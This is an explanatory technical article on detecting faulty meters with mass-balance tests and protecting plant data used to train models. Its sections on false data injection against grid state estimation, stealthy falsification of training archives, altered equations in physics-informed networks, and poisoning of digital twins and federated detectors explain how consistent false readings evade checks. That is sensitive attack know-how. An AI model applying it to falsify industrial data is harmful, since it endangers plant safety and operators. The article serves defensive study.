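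The middle term matters because the two balances share meter 3. When that meter reads too high, the first residual falls and the second rises, so residuals of −5 and 5 are easier to explain than two residuals of 5, which would score 35. Testing each balance separately loses this information. In an example from Tamhane and Mah, a unit with four streams has three balances, one per chemical component. Each residual looks ordinary by itself because the suspected errors in two meters nearly cancel, but the global statistic is 8.46, above its limit of 7.82.

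### Finding the faulty meter

The global test does not identify the faulty meter. One way to find it is to repeat the test, leaving out each meter's reading in turn. Only one balance then remains, so the 95% limit falls to 3.84.

| Meter dropped | Remaining balance | Residual | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stream 3 = stream 4 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | Stream 3 = stream 4 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | Stream 1 = stream 2 + stream 4 | 0 | 0 |
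| 4 | Stream 1 = stream 2 + stream 3 | −5 | 8.33 |

The remaining readings are consistent only when meter 3 is left out, so meter 3 is probably faulty. Its flow, calculated from the other meters, is 100 − 60 = 40.

This works because every meter in the network is redundant, meaning its value could be calculated from the other readings and the balances. An unmetered stream removes a test because one balance is needed to calculate the missing flow. If stream 3 had no meter, the two balances would merge into one. If stream 4 had none either, the first balance would give stream 3, the second would give stream 4, and no balance would be left to check the readings. An error in meter 1 would then pass into both calculated flows.

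Suppose the plant has only the first balance, with meters on streams 1, 2 and 3. The residual of −5 gives a statistic of 25/3 = 8.33 against a limit of 3.84, which shows that something is wrong. But if any one of the three meters is dropped, the balance can no longer be tested. The inlet meter could be reading 5 too low, or either outlet meter 5 too high, and there is no way to tell which from these data.

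Even with a second balance, a leak can look like a faulty meter. Suppose 5 litres per minute leak out at the split and all four meters are correct, reading 100, 60, 35 and 35. The statistic is 10, and dropping either meter 1 or meter 2 brings it to zero. An engineer who relied on this result would recalibrate a working meter and leave the leak unrepaired.

Other physical limits can sometimes show which reading is faulty. In Tamhane and Mah's example of an ammonia plant, the global statistic fell from 15.78 to 0.29 when they dropped the reading for hydrogen in the feed. Dropping a hydrogen reading from later in the process instead gave exactly the same value, but it implied a flow of −273 moles per second at that point, which is impossible. They also showed that the test can miss a fault when the set of relations is incomplete. When they left out three equations for how gas divides at a splitter,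 the statistic fell to 0.08 with every reading still in place, and the test no longer detected the fault.

### Feedwater meters in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants calculate a reactor's heat output largely from the flow and temperature of the water fed to its steam generators. If the flow meter reads too high, the plant runs below its licensed power without its operators knowing. *Process Data Reconciliation in Nuclear Power Plants* (Langenstein and Jansky, 2003) describes a 1,350-megawatt plant whose model had 270 measurements and 123 redundancies. At one steam generator, the measured flow differed from the reconciled flow by up to 13 kilograms per second, or about 2%. After engineers recalibrated the feedwater meters in October 2002, the plant's electrical output rose by about 20 megawatts.

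At the same plant, a feedwater pressure meter drifted during the summer of 2000, and the sum of squared, scaled adjustments, which is equivalent to the global statistic, rose from its usual 70 to 300. With 123 redundancies, noise alone should give an average of 123 and a 95% limit of about 150. A usual value of 70 suggests that the engineers had assumed larger errors than the meters really had. That reduces false alarms, but it also lets a drift grow further before the statistic crosses the limit.

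The software also lists individual suspect measurements. In one report, two pressure meters read 62.185 and 62.188 bar, while the reconciled value for both was 62.972 bar. Comparing the two meters with each other would not have revealed this discrepancy. But the list alone cannot show whether both meters had the same error or the plant model was wrong.

Langenstein and Jansky work for a company that sells the method, and they judge the meters against reconciled values rather than a separate reference instrument. In Nuclear News' *Power uprates* (2026), a manager at Curtiss-Wright, which also sells the method, credits reconciliation with recovering 42 megawatts across six units at Bruce Power in Canada.

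The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the method for estimating reactor power in 2023, subject to 11 conditions. *Final Safety Evaluation Associated for EPRI Technical Report 3002018337* (James, 2023) gives the example of a 3,500-megawatt reactor that could be licensed for 3,549 megawatts if the uncertainty in its power fell from 2% to 0.6%. A wrong correction could be dangerous, however, because operators could unknowingly raise the reactor above its licensed power if the reconciled flow were too low. NRC staff could not estimate the probability of such a failure. One of their conditions limits how far a reconciled value may depart from the measured one, and the same rule would suit a script that corrects training data.

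### From one snapshot to a training archive

Screening an archive means running the test on every row, and a year of one-minute readings has 525,600 rows. At a 95% limit, about 26,280 would fail even if every meter worked perfectly. To get only about one false alarm a year from the four-meter network, an engineer would have to raise the limit from 5.99 to 26.3. The row with the faulty meter, which scores 15, would then pass. The smallest error in meter 3 that could by itself reach the limit would rise from 3.2 to 6.6 litres per minute.

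Averaging makes persistent faults easier to detect. If the noise in successive rows is independent, an hourly mean of 60 readings has a sixtieth of the variance of a single reading. A constant error of 0.5 in meter 3 then adds 9 to the statistic for an hourly mean, compared with 0.15 for a single row. The improvement is smaller in real plants because consecutive readings are generally correlated, as Tamhane and Mah point out. Averages can also hide a stuck sensor, which is easier to detect from the near-zero spread of its raw readings.

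Slow bias is harder to find because it starts out too small to detect. Suppose meter 3 drifts upwards by 0.01 litres per minute each day. The drift alone would take 316 days to push a single row over 5.99, and 41 days to push an hourly mean of independent readings over it. An engineer who found the fault on day 41 would still need to decide what to do with the previous six weeks of slightly wrong readings. Removing only the rows that failed would leave most of the bias in the training set.

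Start-ups cause the opposite problem, in which correct readings fail the test. The balances in the four-meter network assume a steady state, in which inflow equals outflow. If the heat exchanger has to fill first, meter 3 might correctly read 40 while meter 4 correctly reads zero, which gives a statistic of 960.

The guide from Greg Stanley and Associates describes a 1976 method for handling the storage part of this problem by treating the change in a tank's contents as an extra stream. The example tank's balance already does this. The method requires a level meter and readings taken at the same moment. A vessel without a level meter adds an unmetered stream, which leaves one fewer test.

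Shutdowns need separate treatment. Stanley (1982), in *Online Data Reconciliation for Process Control*, reports that flow meters on a shut-down tower at an Exxon chemical plant did not read zero. Stanley could not rely on operators to record every shutdown by hand, so he had the computer compare several key readings with their normal ranges and decide by majority vote whether the tower was running. If it was not, the software set the flow to zero before reconciliation. An analyst could apply the same vote to an archive to separate start-up and shutdown rows from normal operation before testing the data.

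A leak is still a problem because it is a real event that looks like a meter fault. It could last for weeks, and every row recorded during that time could fail the mass balance test even though the meters are accurate.

### Deleting, correcting or flagging failed rows

Once a row has failed, the analyst can delete it, correct it, or keep it with a flag. The table shows each treatment applied to the row with the faulty meter and to the row recorded during the leak.

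| Treatment | Faulty meter 3: 100, 60, 45, 40 | Leak at the split: 100, 60, 35, 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the row | No row | No row |
| Reconcile all four readings | 101, 59, 42, 42 | 98, 62, 36, 36 |
| Drop a suspect meter and recalculate it | 100, 60, 40, 40 | 95, 60, 35, 35 or 100, 65, 35, 35 |
| Flag the row | Original readings, statistic 15 | Original readings, statistic 10 |

Deletion causes the most bias when the rows that fail a balance are concentrated in one kind of event. Suppose an archive of 10,000 rows includes 200 from start-ups, and all 200 fail a steady-state balance. Deleting them removes only 2% of the data but every example of a start-up. A detector trained on the remaining rows would probably raise an alarm each time the plant started. Deletion could also remove the only leak that a maintenance model might have learned from. It also leaves gaps in time series, and one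 missing row can make every window that would have included it unusable.

Deleting even ordinary records can make a model slightly less accurate. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested cleaning methods on materials data extracted from research papers. When the data had no errors, a model-based filter still flagged 4.5% of the records, and removing them raised the prediction error from 0.132 to 0.139. The paper recommends sending flagged records for review or giving them less weight in training. Removing outliers doesn't reliably improve a model either. In *CleanML* (2019), across 560 comparisons on classification tasks, cleaning outliers helped in 31%, made no significant difference in 61% and did harm in 8%.

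Correction keeps the row but can spread one meter's error to the other readings. In the first example, reconciling all four readings lowers meter 3 only from 45 to 42, still 2 above the flow that the other meters imply, and makes the other three readings less accurate. Stanley describes a gross error as "smeared" over all the estimates. He also warns that the meter with the largest adjustment is not necessarily the faulty one. If the inlet meter's error had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, reconciling the first balance alone would move the inlet reading by 4.1 and each outlet reading by less than 0.5, whichever meter was at fault.

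*Flow Fusion* (Sjulstad, Monteiro and Grimstad, 2024) presents a case study of an oil field off Norway where each well had three sources of oil flow data: a physical meter, a physics-based computer model and a machine-learning model. Over ten days in 2021, the physics-based model for one well repeatedly estimated no flow although the well was producing. Including those values pulled the reconciled flow towards zero and set off fault alarms for the well's two sound sources as well. The software needed an additional rule to identify and exclude the bad source. One simple rule the paper suggests is to remove a source only if it triggers an alarm and also shows low production when the well should be producing more.

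These cases contradict the Curtiss-Wright manager's claim that using reconciled data in machine learning keeps measurement errors out of the model. The claim is true only if someone has already found and removed the gross errors. Reconciliation would also have removed the evidence of the leak in the example, since the corrected flows of 98, 62, 36 and 36 balance. It removes ordinary noise from the residuals too, so a detector trained on reconciled rows might treat the small imbalances in live readings as abnormal.

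Correction works best when the error has a recognisable form. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, errors in 15% of the records raised the model's prediction error from 0.132 to 0.175, but cleaning that included repairs brought it down to 0.136. The repairs targeted values that were wrong by a power of ten, and multiplying or dividing by ten recovers the right number. The nearest equivalent in plant data is a column recorded in the wrong unit. The error from a drifting meter has no such recognisable form, and *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (2026) argues that correcting a measurement requires evidence from outside its own channel.

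General-purpose repair software has a mixed record as well. *Automatic Data Repair* (2023) tested 12 algorithms on 12 real data sets and found that some tended to add more errors than they removed. With a suitable algorithm, repair improved later analysis in the great majority of cases. But models trained on perfectly clean data sometimes did worse than models trained on dirty data, perhaps because the data they were later applied to was dirty too.

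Flagging is the safest default for a training archive because it can be reversed. The analyst keeps the original readings and adds the residuals, the statistic, the suspected meter and, once somebody has checked, the cause. The analyst can then keep a start-up in the training set, correct or remove readings affected by a proven meter fault, and leave unexplained rows for later. Review takes time, but most failures occur in consecutive rows, so an engineer can often judge hundreds of rows at once. The flags also have to be kept when the data are exported, unlike the "questionable" and "substituted" fields that Goh and colleagues dropped from SWaT.

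Flags can still bias a model, depending on how the training script uses them. If the script gives every flagged row a tenth of the normal weight, the 200 start-up rows count as only 20. If it supplies the flag to the model as an input, and most flagged rows are start-ups, the model may learn to treat any failed balance as a start-up and overlook a real fault. Flagged rows should also remain in the test set, with separate scores for start-ups, leaks and known meter faults. Removing them would raise the average score by excluding the conditions in which the model is most likely to fail.

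## False data that passes a physical check: grid meters and altered equations

The global test raises an alarm when readings violate the balances, but an attacker who falsifies several meters together can choose readings that satisfy them all. Control centres for electricity grids run much the same test, and Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that it has this weakness in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009). An attacker can also leave the readings alone and change the equation used in the check.

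### The residual test on a power grid

A power grid connects generators and customers through lines that meet at junctions called buses. Meters record the power entering or leaving each bus and the power flowing along each line. Software at the control centre uses these readings to estimate the state of the grid, which in the simplest model is one voltage angle per bus. The angle is how far a bus's alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. The difference in angle between two connected buses determines how much power flows between them.

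The model is

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown angles and e is the list of meter errors. The matrix H has one row per meter and one column per angle. Each entry is the change in that meter's reading when that angle increases by one unit. Engineers work out H from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines.

A grid has more meters than unknown angles, so no set of angles fits every noisy reading exactly. The software calculates the best compromise, x̂, as

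x̂ = (H′WH)⁻¹H′Wz

where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The angles in x̂ would produce the readings Hx̂. The software subtracts these from the actual readings, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. If the result, written ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ, the software reports bad data.

The network of four flow meters fits the same model. Its state consists of the flows in streams 2 and 3, because those two flows determine all four readings.

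| | Flow in stream 2 | Flow in stream 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Meter 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meter 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Meter 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Meter 4 | 0 | 1 |

For the row with the faulty meter, which read 100, 60, 45 and 40, the best estimate is 59 for stream 2 and 42 for stream 3. Those flows would produce readings of 101, 59, 42 and 42. The differences are −1, 1, 3 and −2. Their squares add up to 15, which equals the global statistic because the two tests are the same test written in different notation.

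### Why the residual stays the same

Suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings, and chooses a = Hc, where c is any change in the state. The software's new estimate is

(H′WH)⁻¹H′W(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (H′WH)⁻¹ cancels H′WH. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel, so the residual is the same as before the attack, however large c is. If the genuine readings pass the test, the falsified ones pass too. Lowering the threshold does not help, because the test would then reject genuine readings just as often as falsified ones.

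The false amounts Hc are the changes the meters would show if the grid's state had really changed by c, so the falsified record is a believable record of the same grid in a different state.

Suppose the true readings in the flow network are 100, 60, 40 and 40 litres per minute. An attacker who wants stream 3 to appear 5 litres per minute larger adds 5 to meters 1, 3 and 4, which gives 105, 60, 45 and 45. Both balances still hold, because 60 + 45 = 105 and stream 3 equals stream 4, so the statistic is zero. If the attacker had changed only meter 3, the statistic would have been 15.

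The table shows what an attacker can do with access to different meters in this network.

| Meters the attacker can alter | Change that satisfies both balances |
|---|---|
| Any one | None |
| 1 and 2 | Add the same amount to both |
| Any other pair | None |
| 1, 3 and 4 | Add the same amount to all three |
| 2, 3 and 4 | Add an amount to meter 2 and subtract it from meters 3 and 4 |

The remaining sets of three all include meters 1 and 2, so any three meters are enough. Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls at least m − n + 1 meters can always construct an undetected attack. Here that is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3.

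### How many meters an attacker needs

Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test grids. The last column of the table applies their rule to each grid.

| Test grid | Unknown angles (n) | Meters (m) | Meters that always suffice (m − n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 8 | 27 | 20 |
| 14 buses | 13 | 54 | 42 |
| 30 buses | 29 | 112 | 84 |
| 118 buses | 117 | 490 | 374 |
| 300 buses | 299 | 1,122 | 824 |

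An attacker who can choose the meters needs far fewer. In all five grids, four meters were enough to falsify some part of the estimated state, and on the largest grid an ordinary PC found a suitable set in about 110 milliseconds. The number stays small because each bus connects to only a few others. For example, a bus at the end of a single line affects only four readings, which are the power at that bus and at its neighbour, and the flow at each end of the line.

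An attacker who could reach only a random 30% of the meters had a chance of success of about 0.6 on the 300-bus grid and 0.1 on the 118-bus grid. Falsifying particular angles also takes more meters. On the 300-bus grid, changing any one chosen angle took at most 27 meters if the other angles could change as well, and changing ten chosen angles took between 55 and 140.

In the tests on chosen angles, the false values were 100 times the true estimates. The residual test accepts a falsification of any size, but a simple range limit would reject many values that extreme. An attacker facing both checks would have to make smaller changes.

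### What the attacker has to know

The proof assumes that the attacker knows H and can alter readings before the software uses them. In a longer journal version under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) explain why both are difficult. A grid's layout changes often as crews maintain equipment and parts fail, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are inside guarded substations. Experienced operators might also notice something wrong.

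An attacker could learn part of the grid's layout from public information. The 2009 paper mentions a mapping system that listed every power plant, major substation and high-voltage line in North America. But such a map would not necessarily show which lines were out of service on a given day.

When an attacker's map is outdated, large falsifications are easier to detect than small ones. Suppose a meter's reading changes by 10 megawatts for each unit of c, but the attacker's map gives 9. A false change of one unit leaves that reading 1 megawatt away from what the other falsified meters imply, which might pass as noise. A false change of ten units leaves it 10 megawatts away, which is less likely to pass.

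Attackers' lack of knowledge has probably prevented many attacks on industrial plants. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that sending commands to a controller is easy, but few attackers understand the machinery well enough to do serious damage. It also reports that intruders at US water and energy sites in 2026 copied project files from controllers and manipulated the data on operators' screens. Such files could help an attacker work out how a plant's readings relate to one another.

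Real grids are not linear, so the model z = Hx + e is an approximation. Liu and colleagues concede that it becomes inaccurate on large grids, which may limit the attack there. The full model replaces Hx with a non-linear function h(x), so the attacker must add h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂), which depends on the current state as well as the desired change.

Suppose the heat exchanger in the flow network has a gauge for the pressure lost across it, and this pressure in kilopascals equals the square of the flow in litres per minute, divided by 100. At a flow of 40, the gauge reads 16. To fake a flow of 45, the attacker must also raise the pressure reading by 4.25, to 20.25. If the true flow were 60, the same false increase of 5 would require adding 6.25 to the pressure reading. An attacker who knew the flow was 40 but used a straight-line approximation would add 4 and be wrong by 0.25. For a false increase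 of 20, the approximation would be wrong by 4 kilopascals.

The attack is harder against a non-linear model but still possible. Liu and colleagues cite a 2010 attack that Sandberg and colleagues designed for the non-linear model. It requires less knowledge of the grid than the targeted attacks Liu and colleagues developed.

### Which meters to protect

Guarding the right subset of meters can prevent the attack altogether. If meters 1 and 2 in the flow network are guarded, the attacker can still raise meters 3 and 4 to 45. But meters 1 and 2 read 100 and 60, so stream 3 must be 40. The reading of 45 puts the first balance off by 5 and raises the statistic to 10, above the 95% limit of 5.99.

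Protecting meters 3 and 4 instead would still let the attacker add 5 to the readings of meters 1 and 2. The four readings would be 105, 65, 40 and 40, which satisfy both balances. Meters 3 and 4 measure the same flow, so they give no information about stream 2.

In general, the trustworthy readings must be enough to calculate the whole state by themselves, which means the rows of H for those meters must have rank n. In the flow network, every pair of meters except 3 and 4 meets this condition. The 300-bus grid has 299 unknown angles, so it needs at least 299 trustworthy meters, about 27% of the total. Protecting that many could be expensive, and a badly chosen set of 299 would still let some false data pass the check.

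Even with a well-chosen set of protected meters, small falsifications can go undetected because the test has to tolerate noise. The journal version extends the attack to exploit this tolerance. With meters 1 and 2 protected and no noise in the readings, an attacker could add up to 3.9 litres per minute to meters 3 and 4 before the test statistic reached 5.99. Testing hourly means of 60 independent readings would reduce that limit to about 0.5 litres per minute.

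### The same falsification in a training archive

The derivation does not depend on when the readings arrive, so it applies equally to stored data, where several of the objections are weaker. Someone who edits a historian or an exported file can see all the recorded readings and has time to calculate consistent false values. No operator is watching a live process that might react to them. The attacker may not need a plan of the plant, because a long record of rows such as 100, 60, 40, 40 shows that the first reading equals the sum of the next two.

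Physical protection of meters also does less to secure archived data. Locking meters 1 and 2 in a cabinet does not stop somebody from editing all four columns of a file. Either the readings from those two meters must remain trustworthy all the way from the instrument to the training set, or an engineer needs a separate copy to compare with the file.

Suppose the exchanger warms the water in stream 3 by 10 °C. At the true flow of 40 litres per minute, this takes about 28 kilowatts. If the record shows the flow as 45, a model trained on it to predict heating power from flow will predict 28 kilowatts for 45 litres per minute. The real figure is about 31, so the prediction is 11% too low. If the test set comes from the same falsified archive, the test score will not reveal the error.

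An energy balance could expose this falsification. At 45 litres per minute and a rise of 10 °C, the water would gain about 3.5 kilowatts more than the heater's electricity meter shows. To pass this check, the attacker would also have to lower the recorded temperature rise to 8.9 °C. Each additional independent relation can force the attacker to falsify another reading, and the attack fails if the attacker cannot alter that reading.

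A learned detector may catch readings that satisfy every physical balance but are still unusual. Albarrak, Ghaleb and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Deep Autoencoders and Random Forest Framework*, note that physical checks catch simple falsifications but can miss coordinated, gradual shifts within a plausible range. They trained a combined detector on various simulated attacks, including stealthy ones, and report an F1 improvement of 2.39 percentage points. However, in *ConAML*, Li, Yang and colleagues simulated a power grid and a water treatment system and found that false readings can satisfy linear physical relations and still get past learned detectors. A detector trained on the falsified archive may also have learned to accept the false readings.

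### Altering the equation instead of the readings

A physical check compares readings with an equation that contains numbers somebody has to enter. If one of those numbers is wrong, accurate readings can fail the check and false ones can pass. Some machine-learning models also use physical equations in training, so a wrong number can directly cause errors in the model.

A physics-informed neural network learns to solve an equation. Its training loss measures how far its output is from satisfying the equation and any boundary conditions. A low loss shows only that the output satisfies the equation used in training, though engineers often take it as evidence that the solution is physically correct.

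*Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (McShannon and Dietrich, 2026) tested what happens when that equation is wrong. In one experiment, the network had to calculate fluid flow in a square cavity with a moving lid. The flow depends on the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's momentum with its viscosity. The correct value was 100, and the researchers trained other networks with different values.

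| Reynolds number used in training | Training loss | Difference from the network trained at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00392 | 13.4% |
| 75 | 0.00389 | 27.4% |
| 90 | 0.00324 | 62.5% |
| 100 | 0.00334 | – |
| 105 | 0.01066 | 8.5% |
| 110 | 0.00861 | 9.0% |
| 120 | 0.00691 | 25.0% |
| 150 | 0.00376 | 43.1% |
| 200 | 0.01113 | 56.0% |

Training at the incorrect value of 90 gave a 62.5% error but a slightly lower loss than training at the correct value, so nobody would have suspected a problem from the loss alone.

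The figure of 62.5% is weak evidence about the effect of the altered number. Each row comes from a single training run, and the error is measured against another network, not the true flow. Oddly, halving the Reynolds number changed the result much less than reducing it by 10% did. Chance differences between training runs could explain much of this. In another test, three networks trained with the same wrong value differed more from one another than from the correctly trained network.

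A test at a higher Reynolds number gives better evidence that a low loss can be misleading. When the researchers raised the Reynolds number from 400 to 800, the solution changed by 71% while the loss fell from 0.0088 to 0.0071, averaged over three seeds. The change was smaller for Burgers' equation, a simpler model of fluid motion, where even tripling the viscosity altered the solution by only 8%.

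The problem in one altered run became visible when McShannon and Dietrich compared the network trained at 150 with published reference values for the correct flow. Its error was about twice that of the correctly trained network for horizontal velocity and 1.7 times for vertical velocity. The correctly trained network still had errors of 4.8% and 19.7%, so its low loss did not prove that it was accurate either.

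The researchers also found a way to detect the altered number without outside data. They kept the trained network fixed and measured how well its output satisfied the equation at many Reynolds numbers. Across three seeds, the best fit was between 100 and 105 for the correctly trained networks and between 145 and 155 for those trained at 150. An engineer can compare the best-fitting value with the intended one, but must know which number to test and have a reliable record of what it should be.

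The same problem could affect the example tank. Suppose its inflow exceeds its outflow by 30 litres per minute, and somebody has changed the floor area in the equation from 1 to 1.1 square metres. A network trained on this equation would predict a rise of 27.3 mm per minute instead of 30. If the level started at 642 mm, the tank would overflow after 18.6 minutes, nearly two minutes earlier than the network predicted.

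A mass-balance check that uses the same wrong area might not reveal the change. In one minute, the real rise of 30 mm would leave a residual of 3 litres, well within the tolerance of 15 litres. Measuring the tank's floor with a tape would show whether the area is correct.

### Malware that changed engineering calculations

SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes malware, with components from 2005, that altered engineering and simulation software to produce small, systematic errors. Its likely targets were programs that simulate physical processes, not machine-learning systems. SentinelLABS identified these programs by comparing code patterns and could not establish every target.

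An engineer who doubts a result can repeat the calculation on another computer. To defeat this check, fast16 could spread to other machines on the same network, so a second computer would probably give the same wrong answer. According to Help Net Security, affected engineers would have seen distorted results with no sign of a fault.

This matters for plants that train models on simulated data or use a simulator to check recorded data. If the simulator and the checking program run on the same network, one intruder might be able to alter both. A physical measurement would be a more independent check, as would a calculation on a separately managed system with different software.

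### A learned plant model beside a mass balance

A model of a plant and a physical check can also monitor each other, as in a design that Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues present in *BALLAST* (2026). BALLAST repeatedly changes a plant's network addresses to make the controllers harder for an intruder to find. Before each change, a neural network called a digital twin forecasts whether the resulting delays would push the plant outside its safe limits. The twin retrains periodically on historian data, and the researchers assume an attacker can poison up to 10% of those records.

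A separate program calculates a mass balance for the tank from the level reading and the commands sent to the valve and pump. It does not use the twin's forecasts, so poisoning the twin does not change its result. BALLAST raises an alarm in two situations:

- The twin's forecast agrees with the sensors, but the mass balance fails. This suggests that somebody has falsified the readings and that the twin has learned to accept them.
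- The twin's forecast suddenly disagrees with the sensors, but the mass balance holds. This suggests that the twin is wrong.

Suppose 60 litres per minute flow into the example tank and 30 flow out, so the level should rise by 30 mm per minute. An attacker has falsified the record to show a rise of only 20 mm per minute, and the twin, trained on that record, predicts the same rise. Comparing the twin with the level sensor therefore doesn't reveal the falsification. However, the mass balance is off by 10 litres per minute, or 0.6 cubic metres per hour, which exceeds BALLAST's tolerance of 0.35 cubic metres per hour.

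The second alarm goes off only if a disagreement appears within an hour, because ageing equipment can cause the same disagreement over several weeks. A twin poisoned slowly enough might therefore look like one that needs maintenance.

The poisoning attack counted as successful if a poisoned twin approved an action that took the plant outside its safe limits. It succeeded in 78.5% of trials without the defence and 12.1% with it. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues say they ran 100 trials per attack type, but 100 trials can only give whole percentages, so either the number of trials or the rates must be inexact. The runtime tests used a simulator of SWaT, not the physical plant.

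BALLAST's tolerance of 0.35 cubic metres per hour would let an attacker falsify the example tank's level reading by up to 350 mm an hour. The researchers suggest comparing the level with a running total of the measured flows, which would catch the false readings if the flow readings were genuine.

The design has the same weakness as the tests on grid meters. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues say it does not cover an attacker who knows the mass balance and alters sensor readings and command logs together so that the balance still holds. In the example, the attacker could change the log to show the inlet valve open for 50 seconds of each minute. The recorded inflow would then fall from 60 to 50 litres, which matches the false rise of 20 mm.

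The researchers exclude this attack because it requires access to both the historian and the control logic. That is reasonable for an intruder who has reached only the plant's network, but less so for exported training data, where readings and commands are often columns in the same file. The twin's training also includes a mass-balance term, so if the twin and the separate program took the tank's floor area from the same settings file, changing it there could make both give wrong results.

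## Physical checks as a condition for joining shared training

When several companies train one detector together, they usually keep their readings to themselves, so whoever assembles the detector cannot run a physical check, such as a mass balance, on the data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, a preprint that Jeff Nijsse and three co-authors posted in September 2026, proposes counting a plant's contribution only if its data passes a physical check. In tests on SWaT, this removed most of the damage from poisoning, but most of the false data that an informed attacker had repaired still passed the check.

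### What the server can see

In federated learning, each participant, or client, keeps its data and uses it to train a copy of a shared model. The client then sends a server only its update, the list of changes training made to the model's numbers. The server combines the updates, sends out the new model and starts another round.

If one client's update changes a model parameter by 0.02, the server can't tell whether the change came from genuine or falsified readings. *SpectralKrum* (2025) calls this a critical security problem because the server can't verify where an update came from or whether it is correct.

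Federated averaging, the simplest way to combine updates, takes their mean. If seven clients change a model parameter by 0.02 and three malicious ones change it by −0.10, the mean is −0.016 and the model moves in the wrong direction. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof that no weighted sum of updates can withstand one client that can send arbitrary updates. Robust aggregation rules therefore shrink or ignore unusual updates. For example, taking the median of those ten changes gives 0.02.

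A client that trains on false readings is harder to catch by inspecting its update, because it runs the normal training program and the update can have an ordinary size and direction. Robust aggregation rules also work best when the honest clients resemble one another. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) found that two such rules held up well when the clients' data were nearly alike, and that models were generally more vulnerable when the data differed. Data from a village pumping station and a city treatment works would presumably differ a lot.

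### Learning the relations from a clean record

Engineers first used relations of this kind as live alarms. *Using Process Invariants to Detect Cyber Attacks on a Water Treatment System*, from 2016, describes coding one relation into a plant's controller and then launching three types of stealthy attack. Nijsse and colleagues use such relations to decide whose updates the server should accept. Their method has four steps:

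1. **Find couplings between pumps or valves and flows.** On the example tank, the program would learn that the inlet carries 60 litres per minute when its pump is on and nothing when it is off. The residual is the measured flow minus that expected flow. Rows from moments when the pump is switching do not count.
2. **Find tank balances.** The program fits the change in each tank's level as a weighted sum of flow readings plus a constant. It keeps the balance if this explains at least 60% of the variation. For the example tank, the weights should come out close to 1 mm of rise per litre in and 1 mm of fall per litre out.
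3. **Set the tolerances.** On a separate stretch of normal data, the program finds the 99.9th percentile of each relation's residuals, ignoring their signs, and multiplies it by 1.5. If only one row in 1,000 has a flow residual above 4 litres per minute, the tolerance is 6.
4. **Check the client's data.** A row fails if it breaks at least one relation. If more than 1% of the rows fail, the server leaves that client's update out.

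The form of these relations comes from physics, but their numerical values come from recorded data, so they can also reflect how the plant is usually run. In SWaT attack 34, the attackers switched off pump P101, but the standby pump P102 kept the water flowing. This broke the learned relation between P101 and the flow, and the check detected the attack. But an operator who switched to P102 for maintenance would presumably break the same relation, since P102 never changes state in SWaT's week of normal operation.

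The method also needs clean data for setting tolerances, and a small amount of false data could do a lot of harm. In the SWaT experiment, the stretch used to set tolerances had about 14,200 rows, so only about 14 lay above the 99.9th percentile. About 15 falsified rows, or 75 seconds of data at one row every five seconds, could therefore determine a tolerance. If those rows had flow residuals of 40 litres per minute, the tolerance in the example would rise from 6 to 60, and the check would accept a record in which the pump runs while the inlet meter reads zero.

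This does not make the method circular, because a plant can protect a few days of recording more easily than an archive of several years. *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection* (Feng, Palleti and colleagues, 2019) suggests collecting the clean record while the plant is disconnected from the company's office network. That would keep out remote intruders, but an insider or a drifting sensor could still corrupt the record. The relations can also come from sources other than the readings. Finding them by hand requires an expert to study each plant separately, so *InvarLLM* (2024) uses a language model to draw them from plant documents and then tests them on recorded data.

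### Ten clients from one plant

For the main experiment, Nijsse and colleagues kept one SWaT row every five seconds and divided the normal record by date. They used the first 30% to learn the relations and tolerances, and another 20% to set the alarm threshold and to provide trusted data for the server. They split the rest into ten shards, one per client, each covering about six and a half hours.

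Three of the ten clients were malicious. They spliced recordings of SWaT attacks into a quarter of their rows and presented them as normal operation, so that the shared autoencoder would learn to accept those attacks. They also sampled the attack rows more heavily, so that these made up half of what they trained on. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds, choosing new malicious clients and target attacks each time, and ran smaller tests on WaDi and BATADAL.

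The check rejected none of the 25 honest shards from the three data sets. In the worst shard, 0.51% of rows failed, about half the limit. Crude fabrications failed by a wide margin. Shifting SWaT's pump and valve columns by five minutes leaves the values in each column unchanged, and multiplying all the flows by 1.3 keeps them in a plausible range. Still, no batch altered in either way passed on SWaT or BATADAL.

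The lack of rejections among the 25 honest shards is limited evidence that honest clients would be accepted. Even if the shards were independent, a true rejection rate of up to 11% would be compatible with this result, and they are not independent because they are slices of only three recordings. The ten SWaT clients share the same tanks, pumps and instruments, so relations learned from one part of the record naturally fit the others. The researchers describe the set-up as a model of a utility with several sites of the same design. Companies with different plants would need separate relations for each plant, and the server would have to trust the clean record each company used to learn them.

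### How many attacks break a relation

Nijsse and colleagues count an attack as covered if more than 1% of its rows break at least one relation. Their first set of relations, three couplings and two balances, covered 12 of SWaT's 35 labelled attacks. One it missed was the ten-hour attack, which drains water through the backwash of the ultrafiltration stage.

The researchers then loosened the settings for learning relations. For example, a balance now had to explain only 40% of the variation in a tank's level changes. This produced nine relations (six couplings and three balances), which covered 20 of the 35 attacks. The long attack now broke one tank's balance in 89% of its rows, while the share of honest rows that failed rose only from 0.21% to 0.36%.

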